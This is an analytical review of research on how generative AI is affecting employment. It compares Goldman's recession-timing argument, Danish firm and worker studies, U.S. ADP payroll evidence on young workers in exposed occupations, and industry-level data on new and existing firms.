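In October 2026, the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs applied this history to AI. He argued that automation disrupts work only modestly while the economy is healthy and speeds up in slowdowns, so the larger job losses may not come until a recession. *Goldman economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare* (Lichtenberg, 2025) covered a similar argument that his colleagues David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei had made a year earlier in a note on "jobless growth".

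Briggs's most visible evidence is a chart of the share of Americans in routine jobs. The share fell in steps, one in each of four downturns (the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020), and never returned to its old level, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This is essentially Jaimovich and Siu's finding with another recession added. A steady decline combined with high cyclicality could produce similar steps.

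The note also contains new estimates, based on three methods that Zhao Ying describes in the Chinese news report *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*. The first uses data on the whole economy. The second compares industries by their productivity growth, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. Without that adjustment, idle machines in a slump would look like technological decline. The third follows 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, including photo processors, typists, telephone operators and travel agents.

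| Estimate | Average effect | Additional effect in a weak economy |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, for each 1% rise in productivity due to technology | +0.3 to 0.4 points | +0.1 to 0.2 points when unemployment is rising |
| Employment in the 25 occupations over five years | −25% | −4% for each extra point of national unemployment |

The first two methods give similar average effects on unemployment, which fade after about two years in the economy-wide estimates. They imply that each 1 percent of productivity growth displaces up to 0.6 percent of workers and slows hiring by 0.2 percent. Goldman expects AI to raise productivity by 15 percent eventually, so the note multiplies these effects by 15 to get its headline figures of up to 9 percent of workers displaced and a further 3 percent drag from slower hiring. This assumes that a 15 percent gain has 15 times the effect of a 1 percent gain.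 But after a very large gain, cheaper products may no longer create enough new demand to offset the jobs lost, as happened in cotton.

The industry estimate is the better evidence for the recession claim because it starts from a measured change in productivity and shows that the same change raises unemployment more when the job market is already weakening. The extra 4 percent for the 25 occupations is harder to interpret because total employment falls by roughly 1 percent whenever unemployment rises by a point, and it falls by more in cyclical occupations. Longshoremen and shipping clerks, both on the list, have less work whenever trade slows. Faster automation could therefore account for at most about 3 of the 4 percentage points, and perhaps much less.

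Zhao also reports that employment in these occupations fell more because people left than because hiring weakened. The separation rate rose in 19 of the 25, by 3.8 percentage points on average, while the hiring rate fell in 13, by 0.7 points on average. German factories, by contrast, adjusted to robots mostly by hiring fewer young people. The difference may come from the choice of occupations. When employment in an occupation shrinks by a quarter in five years, ordinary turnover may not reduce it fast enough, and some workers may also leave because they see no future in the job.

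No recession has tested the claim for AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that American layoffs stayed unusually low that year, and that Goldman's outlook for 2027 forecasts continued growth, with displacement having a larger impact in later years. The theory predicts low layoffs during an expansion, but layoffs would also be low if AI were not going to displace many people, so they can't help decide between the two explanations.

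AI might affect jobs differently from earlier automation. A firm can give its staff new software without stopping production, which weakens the argument that slumps are the cheapest time to adopt it, although reorganising jobs around the software still takes time. AI can also do much of the non-routine office work that past recessions largely spared, so Tasci worries that the next recession could displace large numbers of people who do this work.

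Finance and information are both heavy users of AI, but employment swings widely with the economy only in information. Deep job cuts in information during the next recession would therefore be weak evidence about AI's effect, because the industry would probably shed workers anyway. Unusually deep cuts in finance, without a banking crisis to explain them, would be much better evidence that employers had been waiting for a recession to make cuts that AI allowed.

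## Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023

Danish firms that adopted AI early have since hired fewer people than their earlier growth suggested they would, with no sign of extra layoffs. The evidence is in *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank that links an official survey of firms' AI use to a monthly register of every wage payment in the country. There has not yet been a recession to show how employers will use AI when business is bad.

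The survey can identify firms that first used AI in 2023, which is unusually early. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, dropped its AI questions in 2022, but Statistics Denmark kept asking them, so Bonin and colleagues could tell new users from old ones. An early start matters because employment adjusts slowly and firms without AI soon became too unusual to make a good comparison. The share of surveyed firms using AI, mainly to generate text and code, rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025. By September 2026, 59 percent of Danish firms used it, according to Nationalbanken's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026).

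### Comparing each firm with its own path

The firms that adopted AI in 2023 were larger than other firms, and more of their employees had degrees and worked in AI-exposed occupations, where AI can do or help with many tasks. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026), which uses other Danish surveys, also found that larger firms and those with better digital infrastructure were more likely to adopt. Such firms may have been growing at a different rate from others before they used any AI. If so, someone who simply compared the two groups would mistake that difference for an effect of AI.

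Bonin and colleagues therefore used each firm's employment in 2021 and 2022 to estimate the path it was already on, and extended that path forward. They then compared adopters with firms that reported no AI use in the same detailed industry and month:

gap = adopters' average departure from their own paths − non-adopters' average departure from theirs

Two invented firms show how much the prior path can change the answer.

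| | Jobs, Jan 2021 | Jobs, Jan 2023 | Path for Jan 2025 | Actual jobs, Jan 2025 | Change since 2023 | Departure from path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 100 | 110 | 121 | 110 | 0% | −9% |
| Non-adopter | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | −2% | −2% |

Since January 2023, the adopter has fallen further below its earlier trend than the non-adopter has. The adopter had been growing by 10 percent every two years but has since kept its workforce steady, which leaves it 9 percent below trend. The non-adopter has shrunk slightly and is 2 percent below its trend, so the gap is −7 percentage points. Comparing only the changes in workforce since January 2023 would make AI look mildly good for jobs.

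This method is weak because growth may slow for reasons other than AI. The paths are based on two years when Denmark was recovering from the pandemic. Suppose adopters had been growing by 6 percent a year and non-adopters by 2 percent, and an ordinary slowdown then halved everyone's growth. Each year, adopters would fall another 3 points below their paths and non-adopters another 1 point. After three years, the difference between the two shortfalls would be about 6 percent, even if AI had no effect.

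Data from before 2023 cannot rule this out. Both groups stayed close to their paths in those years, but Bonin and colleagues had fitted the paths to the same years, which removed any steady difference in growth between the groups. They do not claim that AI caused the gap. A firm might adopt AI and plan to hire less as part of the same strategy.

### Less hiring at small firms

| Group at adopting firms | Employment compared with path |
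|---|---|
| All workers, after two years | −6% |
| All workers, late 2025 | −11% |
| Firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents, late 2025 | −15% |
| Larger firms, late 2025 | No clear change |
| AI-exposed occupations | −25% |
| Other occupations | −7% |
| Workers with under two years at the firm | −24% |

Full-time equivalents count two half-time employees as one. A firm can fall below a rising employment path while still growing, so an 11 percent shortfall does not mean that adopters cut 11 percent of their staff.

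The best evidence that AI contributed to the shortfall is that it was more than three times as large in exposed occupations as in less exposed ones. A general slowdown would not obviously cause that difference, unless firms had hired unusually many programmers and marketers in the boom. If the figures for the two groups average out to the overall 11 percent, about a fifth of adopters' jobs were in exposed occupations, and around half of the missing jobs were in less exposed ones. If the 7 percent shortfall in less exposed occupations had nothing to do with AI and affected every occupation equally, AI would account for the remaining 18 points in exposed occupations, or about 4 percent of total employment. This estimate may be too low, because a firm that needs fewer analysts may also need fewer people to support them.

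Large adopters also moved away from exposed occupations, but they added enough other jobs to keep their total headcount on trend. Large firms have more kinds of work to expand into. They may also count as adopters when only one department uses AI, which would dilute any effect. The Dutch study of automation spikes found a similar difference between smaller and larger firms.

Bonin and colleagues ranked small adopters and small non-adopters separately by their growth relative to their earlier paths. Firms at the top of each ranking grew about equally fast, but adopters at the median and below grew less than non-adopters at the same rank. Perhaps firms with plenty of orders still hire when they use AI, while firms with weaker demand use it to avoid filling posts. Because the ranking uses growth after adoption, it doesn't show whether firms with a stronger employment trend beforehand were safer.

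Adopters adjusted by hiring fewer people, and separations did not rise. The tenure figures fit this well. If 40 of every 100 workers at a typical firm had been there less than two years, a 24 percent fall in that group would remove about ten of them, which is nearly the whole shortfall. Young university graduates were affected most, and the average age of adopters' workforces rose.

Attrition seems to have protected incumbent workers better at these firms than it protected telephone operators, probably because employment needed to fall only 11 percent below its expected path over almost three years. A firm whose expected path is rising may not need anyone to leave, because it can create fewer new jobs instead.

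Wages at adopting firms did not respond, but this is limited evidence that AI had no effect on pay, as the same economists acknowledge in slides on an earlier version, *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026). If AI lowered junior programmers' pay everywhere, a comparison between firms would miss it. Average pay at a firm also tends to rise when it hires fewer young people, which could hide slower pay growth for those who stay.

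### The people who were not hired

Nobody has followed the people whom adopters would otherwise have hired. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, thinks they found jobs elsewhere, because there is no clear effect on total employment. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that she considers the longer-run effect highly uncertain, since AI could also create new businesses and jobs. According to Myllerup (2026), in *Nationalbanken*, she would call the results only a sign that firms are adapting, not a sign that AI has begun to take Danish jobs.

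Total employment can't show whether the affected workers are out of work or in other jobs, because the small adopters employ too few people. If these firms accounted for 4 percent of Danish jobs and their employment fell 15 percent short, the missing jobs would be 0.6 percent of the total, a difference that ordinary fluctuations could hide. Employment rates by age are a little more informative, because young people bore more of the reduction. Bonin and colleagues found no clear divergence between young and older workers in national records, which supports Krogstrup's view but doesn't prove it.

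In the same slides, they suggest that AI has spread slowly compared with Denmark's normal churn, so these workers end up at other employers. This is plausible, but, as with the telephone operators, churn adds no jobs by itself, so other employers would also have to create some. Faster growth in industries that use less AI, which the slides mention as another part of the explanation, could supply those jobs.

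### What lay behind the decline in exposed industries

AI-exposed industries as a whole also fell below their earlier trends. Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of this shortfall to firms adopting AI. The rest arose because exposed industries contained more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI.

The slides measure an industry's exposure by the share of its jobs in January 2023 that were at firms adopting AI that year. With that measure, simple arithmetic separates the two parts:

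industry's departure from path = non-adopters' departure + share of jobs at adopters × (adopters' departure − non-adopters' departure)

The first term measures what happened to firms in the industry regardless of AI, and the second measures how much worse adopters did than non-adopters. In the invented example below, adopters fall 5 points further than non-adopters in both industries.

| | Industry A | Industry B | Difference in points |
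|---|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs at adopters | 10% | 50% | 40 |
| Non-adopters' departure from path | 0% | −6% | −6 |
| Adopters' departure from path | −5% | −11% | −6 |
| Industry's departure from path | −0.5% | −8.5% | −8 |
| Part due to adopters doing worse than peers | −0.5 | −2.5 | −2 |
| Part common to all firms in the industry | 0 | −6 | −6 |

Industry B does 8 points worse than industry A, and adoption accounts for 2 of those points. In a simple count, industry B's adopters contribute 5.5 points of its 8.5-point shortfall, because they have half the jobs and an 11 percent shortfall. They would have contributed 3 of those points even if they had done no worse than the industry's other firms.

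This may partly explain why the June slides emphasise adopters more than the September paper does. According to the slides, firms that used AI throughout drove the industry results, and employment at firms that never adopted developed favourably. That favourable trend is hard to reconcile with a decline at both adopters and non-adopters. The September split is more informative because it compares adopters with their peers, but the change of emphasis within three months is a reason not to treat "a quarter" as a precise figure.

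The remaining three quarters could have several causes other than AI. Exposed industries may be more cyclical, so a general slowdown would have pushed them further below their previous trends than it pushed other industries. Higher interest rates or the end of a pandemic boom in digital services could also have had this effect.

AI could still account for some of the remainder. Firms that began using it in 2024 or 2025 might also have cut their hiring, but a split based on 2023 adopters would not count them as adopters. A translation agency that doesn't use AI can also lose work because its customers now use a chatbot. AI's share of the effect could therefore be more than a quarter. It could also be less, since adopters may have fallen behind their peers for reasons unrelated to AI.

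Employment fell below trend in the industries where AI use was most common, but someone who looked only at industry totals could have overstated the role of adoption about fourfold. Exposure predicted which industries would fall below trend, mostly because of something that also affected their firms without AI. Separating the two effects requires data on adopters and non-adopters in the same industry. That comparison removes whatever the industry's firms have in common, so the headline estimate of 11 percent cannot show whether adoption reduces employment more in shrinking, cyclical or low-churn industries.

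### Chatbot users in exposed occupations

Another large Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), found almost no effect on employment or pay. It surveyed workers in 11 occupations where AI chatbots are especially useful, including software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the late 2024 round. The study linked their answers to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT launched.

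Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users at workplaces without encouragement, and other users earned 4 percent more. But both groups already earned more before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and the advantage disappeared when Humlum and Vestergaard measured changes from that month. Their estimates rule out an average effect on earnings or recorded hours of more than 2 percent in either direction. They found no gain even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day.

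Comparing workplaces gave similar results. About 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbot use, and total hours at their workplaces changed by the same amount as at other workplaces, again to within 2 percent. Staff employed there before ChatGPT did not lose hours, counting any work they later did for other employers. Job creation and destruction also stayed stable.

Work did change inside these firms. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with an active AI policy had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or fitting the tools into existing routines. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Users were also more likely to have moved into a new occupation. Between November 2022 and December 2024, their working time in their latest occupation grew by about 4 percent of a full-time job more than non-users' did. Chatbots may have helped them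 enter unfamiliar work, or they may have turned to chatbots because the work was unfamiliar.

Young workers' share of employment fell in several of the 11 occupations, as it has in the United States. Between October 2022 and December 2024, the early-career share fell by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of roughly 8 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard examined how much of this decline could have come from workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Their estimates are consistent with a fall of up to 0.33 points at those workplaces, which made up 43 percent of the total, so adoption could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, which is less than a quarter of the decline.

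This agrees fairly well with the central bank's split, although one calculation covers young workers and the other whole industries. In both, most of the decline in exposed work had causes other than the employer's own use of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard mention as possible causes the wider economy and hiring freezes by employers that expected AI to replace workers but had not yet adopted it.

### Whether the two studies conflict

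| | Bonin and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Latest records | Late 2025 | December 2024 |
| Who counts as an adopter | Firms that first reported using AI in 2023 | Workers who use chatbots, and workplaces that encourage it |
| Who is compared | Firms in the same detailed industry | Workers and workplaces in 11 exposed occupations |
| Treatment of the past | Each firm's own trend in 2021 and 2022 | Changes since November 2022, with a shared trend for adopters in some estimates |
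| Effect on employment or hours at adopters | −6% after two years, −11% by late 2025 | No more than 2% either way |
| Effect on pay | None found | None found |

The two studies agree that people who already had jobs kept them at about the same wage. In the central bank's results, the harm falls on people whom firms did not hire. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed employed workers, so their survey would mostly miss this group, but their workplace estimates should show a fall in hiring. The two studies therefore do disagree about employment at the firms that adopted AI.

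The extra year of data explains only part of why one study found a shortfall of 11 percent and the other found none. Two years after January 2023 is almost the same date as December 2024, and at that point Bonin and colleagues already estimated a 6 percent shortfall, well outside the 2 percent that Humlum and Vestergaard allow.

The results may differ partly because of who counts as an adopter. At workplaces where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 percent of workers had still used one at work. Comparing workplaces that encourage chatbots with those that don't therefore compares more AI use with less, which should produce a smaller gap than comparing AI use with none. Firms that adopted AI in 2023 also had more time to change their hiring than some of the workplaces encouraging chatbots in late 2024.

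Firm size could also matter, because large workplaces contribute more workers to a survey and Bonin and colleagues found no shortfall at large firms. But the pattern in their June slides is similar when larger firms get more weight, so size is less convincing as the main explanation.

The treatment of earlier growth seems a more likely explanation. The invented adopter with 110 employees had no change in employment since 2023, slightly better than its comparison firm, but was 9 percent below the level projected from its own earlier growth. A method that measures changes since late 2022 would show little or no harm, while one that projects each firm's earlier growth would show a lot. Both could describe the firm correctly. They differ in what they assume about whether it would have kept growing without AI, which payroll records can't show directly.

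Humlum and Vestergaard adjust some estimates for trends, but in a way that could hide a slow decline. They fit the adopters' trend to the years before and after ChatGPT's release, so the trend absorbs part of any effect that builds up gradually. They note that this shrinks their estimate for occupational moves from about 4 percent to 1.3 percent. The adjustment cannot explain all their null results, because the monthly earnings estimates omit it and still rule out changes above 3 percent.

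The central bank's estimate of AI's effect is probably too large, because it depends on the assumption that a boom would have continued for three more years. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimate probably covers too early a period to show much of a change that happens through firms leaving vacancies unfilled. Extending their records to late 2025 would help test this. If small firms that encourage chatbot use still employed as many people as similar firms that don't, the 11 percent shortfall would look more like a break in the growth trend than an effect of AI.

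## Generative AI and United States industries since 2022

An American industry's employment record before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 seems to have been a poor guide to whether it lost jobs afterwards. Software is the clearest case. *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) found that the share of employment in science, technology, engineering and mathematics had risen by more than 50 percent since 2010, mainly because of growth in software and other computer occupations. But *AI and the Two Margins of Work* reports that payroll employment in computer systems design, the industry most directly exposed to large language models, has fallen from its late-2022 peak.

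Health care had also been growing for years, and it kept hiring, so a rising employment trend preceded a decline in one industry and further growth in another. The trend was similarly misleading in cotton, steel and cars, where employment rose until demand stopped responding strongly to lower prices.

An industry's classification as manufacturing was a misleading guide to its exposure to generative AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) ranks occupations by how much of their work a language model could help with. Customer service representatives, accountants and software developers are near the top, and most of them work in services. Warehouse labourers, packaging machine operators and cleaners are near the bottom.

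Cyclicality has had little chance to affect who gains and loses work, because there has been no recession since 2022. Unemployment was still only 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026).

A few industries are not enough to show how well earlier employment trend, churn and cyclicality predict job gains and losses in general. The broadest comparison so far covers 72 industries, but it sorts them by exposure to AI and leaves out these three measures.

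### The size of the white-collar decline

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports estimates from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to roughly 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

The occupational index of Deming and colleagues helps show the scale of the white-collar decline. If total payroll employment is now about 158 million, the white-collar share has fallen from about 21.1 to 20.2 percent in three and a half years. At that pace, the group would lose about 12 percent of its share in a decade. That is fast, but a little slower than the decline in sales occupations, which lost about 16 percent of their share between 2012 and 2022 as shopping moved online. The comparison is rough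 because the white-collar figures may group jobs by industry instead of occupation.

The mix of occupations was already changing quickly before generative AI could have had much effect. According to a summary on the blog Marginal Revolution of work by Deming and colleagues, the United States had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013. The summary describes 1990 to 2017 as the most stable period for occupations in nearly 150 years, and the most recent four years as more disruptive than any since the 1970s. Those four years include the pandemic, so the rapid occupational change during them is weak evidence about AI.

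A low reading would not have been reassuring either, because even important technologies often spread gradually. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2024), which published an earlier version of the research, gives steam power and electricity as examples and says it is probably too early to assess AI's full effect.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published their results in August 2025 and revised them a year later. They used firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with a total of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, and sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI.

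Researchers found no widespread loss of jobs at these firms. Total employment rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 percent.

Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues express the gap as a shortfall from the path of less exposed occupations:

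shortfall = 1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was thus 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed occupations. Nearly half of that shortfall reflects growth in the less exposed occupations. Without that growth, the same fall in exposed occupations would have been a shortfall of 11 percent.

Older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall. The gap for young workers came from reduced hiring, as it did at the Danish firms that adopted AI. Young people also became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this decline was no smaller in highly exposed work than in work with little exposure. Base pay hardly diverged, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

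Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. They separated occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the model from those where they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell where handing over whole tasks was common, by about 10 percent for each standard deviation in this kind of use, but showed no clear relationship with working with the model. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern.

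### What remains after firm-level shocks

The gap could arise because young people in exposed occupations tend to work for firms that cut hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposure groups within the same firm and month. In simplified form, their equation for each age group is

log(workers in an exposure group at a firm) = firm's overall change that month + group's usual size at the firm + effect of exposure that month

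If a bank cuts every group of young staff by 10 percent, the first term accounts for the whole cut and exposure appears to have no effect. If it cuts young analysts by 15 percent and young cleaners by 5 percent, the difference of about 10 percent counts towards the effect of exposure.

| Estimate for ages 22–25, relative to the least exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth, log points | Second most exposed fifth, log points |
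|---|---|---|
| August 2025 release | −11.7 | −10.5 |
| Revised data, same firm-size rules as in 2025 | −5.3 (not significant) | −12.8 |
| Revised data, nearly all firms | −6.8 | −11.3 |

A fall of 7 log points is about 7 percent, and a fall of 11 is slightly under 11 percent, so roughly a third to a half of the 19 percent gap seems to remain within firms. This fraction is approximate because the within-firm estimates use fewer firms and a different comparison group.

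The rest may still be related to AI. If a firm's customers start using a chatbot instead of its services, or if the firm uses AI to avoid hiring in every department, employment falls across the whole firm and the method removes that decline from the estimates. But the remaining estimates fit an AI explanation imperfectly, because the second most exposed group now has a larger decline than the most exposed one.

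The estimate for the most exposed group fell by more than half after the researchers improved how they match ADP's job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. The headline figure in earlier versions was a within-firm decline, first of 13 percent and then of 16 percent, whereas in the revised study it is the simple 19 percent gap. That gap was already 15 percent in July 2025 and grew by 4 points over the next 11 months.

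### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax rules

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and may have slowed hiring in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how strongly each occupation had responded to interest rates in the past. Young workers' employment grew by 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, both with and without the adjustment.

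The adjustment is limited because its measure comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, such as construction. It could miss the effect of expensive borrowing on software firms that depend on investors. Better evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept growing after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

Technology firms also hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, so their later cuts may have corrected for hiring too many people. From 2022, a change in American tax law stopped firms from immediately deducting research spending, including the cost of developing software, which made programmers more expensive. To address both points, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis without computer occupations, which hardly changed the estimates, and separately without technology firms, which made them only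 slightly smaller.

Firms outside technology may also have over-hired, but longer employment records allow a broader check. In firms with records back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points early in the pandemic and had returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. It then fell by about another 17 points. A decline that only reversed the pandemic boom should have stopped at the 2018–2019 level.

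Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point difference fell to 9 points. In the larger sample that begins in 2021, it fell from 19 to 6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI is also good at the kind of written, formal knowledge that graduates learn, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect. The data can't show which explanation is right.

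### The same exposure in factories and offices

The revised study also compares sectors, the closest it comes to testing the manufacturing label. The table shows how young workers' employment changed between 2022 and 2024 in the ADP data and in the American Community Survey, a large official survey of households. The gap is employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth.

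| Sector | Most exposed jobs, ADP | Gap, ADP | Most exposed jobs, survey | Gap, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −6% | −23 points | −8% | −21 points |
| Trade, transport and utilities | +4% | −11 points | −6% | −5 points (not significant) |
| Leisure and other services | +5% | −8 points | +6% | −2 points (not significant) |
| Education, health and public administration | +7% | −7 points | +13% | +25 points |
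| Goods-producing industries | +8% | −4 points | +2% | +6 points (not significant) |

Among young workers, exposure to generative AI was associated with a large relative decline in employment in professional services, information and finance, but with little or none in manufacturing, construction and mining. Employment of young people in highly exposed occupations still grew in schools, hospitals and government. An occupation's exposure was therefore not enough to predict what happened to young workers, because their sector also mattered.

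The large gap may exist because banks, consultancies and software firms used AI earlier and more heavily. The exposed occupations also differ by sector, with many programmers in one and office clerks in another. Or these services may have slumped in 2023 and 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the effects of that slump would be wrongly attributed to AI. Part of the gap also comes from the least exposed jobs in these services, which grew by 17 percent in the ADP data.

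For the economy as a whole, the gap over these two years was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points, and not statistically significant, in the official survey. ADP's sample has too many large firms and exposed jobs to represent the country, and young workers may have moved to firms outside it. The survey also has a problem, because the Census Bureau revised its population estimates in 2024. Without the official weights, the positive gap in education, health and public administration falls from 25 to 11 points. The two sources agree best on white-collar services, and applying the 19 percent figure to the whole economy would be unwise.

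### Existing and entering firms, 1978 to 1998

Jobs lost at existing firms may reappear at new ones, and a sample of surviving firms would not include those new jobs. Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang studied this in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, published in November 2026. Both work at micro1, a company that recruits people to train and evaluate AI models, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University.

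Census records show that as computers spread between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while older firms had a net loss of about a million a year. By 1998, firms started since 1978 accounted for 42 percent of payroll employment.

Esposito and Zhang then measured 84 industries' exposure to automation by matching 1980s patents to the occupations each industry employed in 1980. The table shows how employment differed in industries that were one standard deviation more exposed, as a percentage of the industry's total employment in 1978. The comparisons are between industries in the same broad sector, and standard errors are in brackets.

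| Year | Firms from before 1977 | Firms that entered later | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | −5.0 (1.8) | +0.8 (1.3) | −4.1 (2.1) |
| 1990 | −6.8 (4.9) | +5.4 (3.8) | −1.5 (6.3) |
| 1998 | −9.4 (6.6) | +5.9 (7.2) | −3.5 (9.8) |

Existing firms in exposed industries fell behind first, and new entrants later made up part of the loss. Only the early loss is statistically clear, and even that depends on how one measures exposure. When Esposito and Zhang ranked industries by how much routine mental work they involved, existing firms in exposed industries had no shortfall in 1982.

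The comparison within sectors also leaves out the differences between sectors. Across all 84 industries, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with about 35 points less employment growth by 1998, but within sectors the difference was only 3.5 points. In the computing era, an industry's broad sector would therefore have predicted whether it grew or shrank much better than exposure did among industries in the same sector.

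### No clear pattern across industries since 2022

For the AI period, Esposito and Zhang used official records of jobs gained and lost at individual establishments in 72 industries. Between the end of 2022 and early 2026, new establishments in the average industry added jobs equal to 16.2 percent of its 2019 employment. Existing establishments, including those that closed, lost a net 13.6 percent.

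Neither jobs from openings nor jobs at existing establishments varied clearly with exposure to language models. Within broad sectors, industries one standard deviation more exposed had 0.2 points more jobs from openings and 1.1 points fewer at existing establishments, each with a standard error of about 1.9 points. Their total employment grew by 0.9 points less, with a standard error of 1.0. Unlike in the computing era, leaving out the adjustment for sectors hardly changed the estimate for total employment.

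This could mean that AI has not affected the number of jobs, or that its effect was too small to detect. With a standard error of 1.0, the true difference in total employment could be anywhere from a loss of nearly 3 points to a gain of about 1. The average industry grew by only 2.6 percent over the period, so some effects in this range would matter a great deal to an industry.

Esposito and Zhang's model shows why the effect might be small for now. If AI's full efficiency gain arrived all at once, paid hours in the model would fall by 4.6 percent, because firms would need less labour immediately but take time to find more customers. If the same gain is spread over seven years, firms expand and new products appear in the meantime, so hours fall by at most 0.23 percent before recovering. These figures depend on assumptions about how fast firms adjust and how much more efficient AI becomes,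 so they illustrate a possible explanation without confirming it.

The ADP results lead to a similar conclusion without the model. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 19 percent shortfall among them amounts to at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 = 0.011

or about 1 percent of all jobs. Every industry has some exposed workers, so the difference between a typical industry and one that is a standard deviation more exposed would be smaller still. Esposito and Zhang's method would need a difference of about 2 percent to detect it reliably. The entire drop in young workers' employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report could therefore be real and leave no visible trace in industry totals.

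Payroll records may also miss some of the jobs that AI creates. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies in which firm formation rose by roughly 10 to 20 percent in industries where AI helps most with starting or running a business. Many new businesses have no employees, and the number of such businesses rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Most of these businesses are part-time and no evidence links the increase to AI, but someone who leaves a payroll job to work alone would count as a loss in the official job figures even if that person earned more.

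### Few layoffs and few openings

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. As Irwin and Brown report, the researchers attribute the gap to people employers never hired. They also warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The estimate has the same weakness as the Danish one because it assumes earlier growth would have continued.

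Official figures are consistent with slow hiring. In October 2026, employers had 7.7 million openings and made 5.4 million hires (3.4 percent of employment), while 5.2 million people left their jobs, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that payrolls shrank slightly in November, when economists had expected 90,000 new jobs. Newsroom America's report on the same release says that employment in every major industry showed little or no change.

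Job openings had been rising, especially in fields that AI might be expected to hurt. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, found that finance and professional services led the increase in October. The openings rate reached 4.6 percent, up from 4.0 percent in December 2025 but far below its peak of 7.5 percent in March 2022. This suggests that employers in exposed industries are still looking for staff.

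More openings do not always mean more hiring, however. Hires fell by 104,000 in the month that openings rose, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling. Openings may therefore have become a less reliable guide to a displaced worker's chances of finding a job.

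When firms shrink without layoffs, an industry's past churn can help predict how sharply openings will fall. Suppose two firms with 100 workers each cut five jobs this way over a year. At the first, 40 people leave in a normal year, so the firm hires 35 replacements instead of 40, and openings fall by an eighth. At the second, ten people leave, so it hires five instead of ten, and openings fall by half. Incumbents keep their jobs at both firms, but the percentage fall in openings is four times as large at the low-turnover firm, leaving only five for new entrants and workers displaced elsewhere.

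Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for workers of all ages and levels of exposure. An industry that had more churn than others before 2022 may still have more, since such differences tended to last in the Maryland data. But if churn falls everywhere, an industry's past churn will overstate its current openings.

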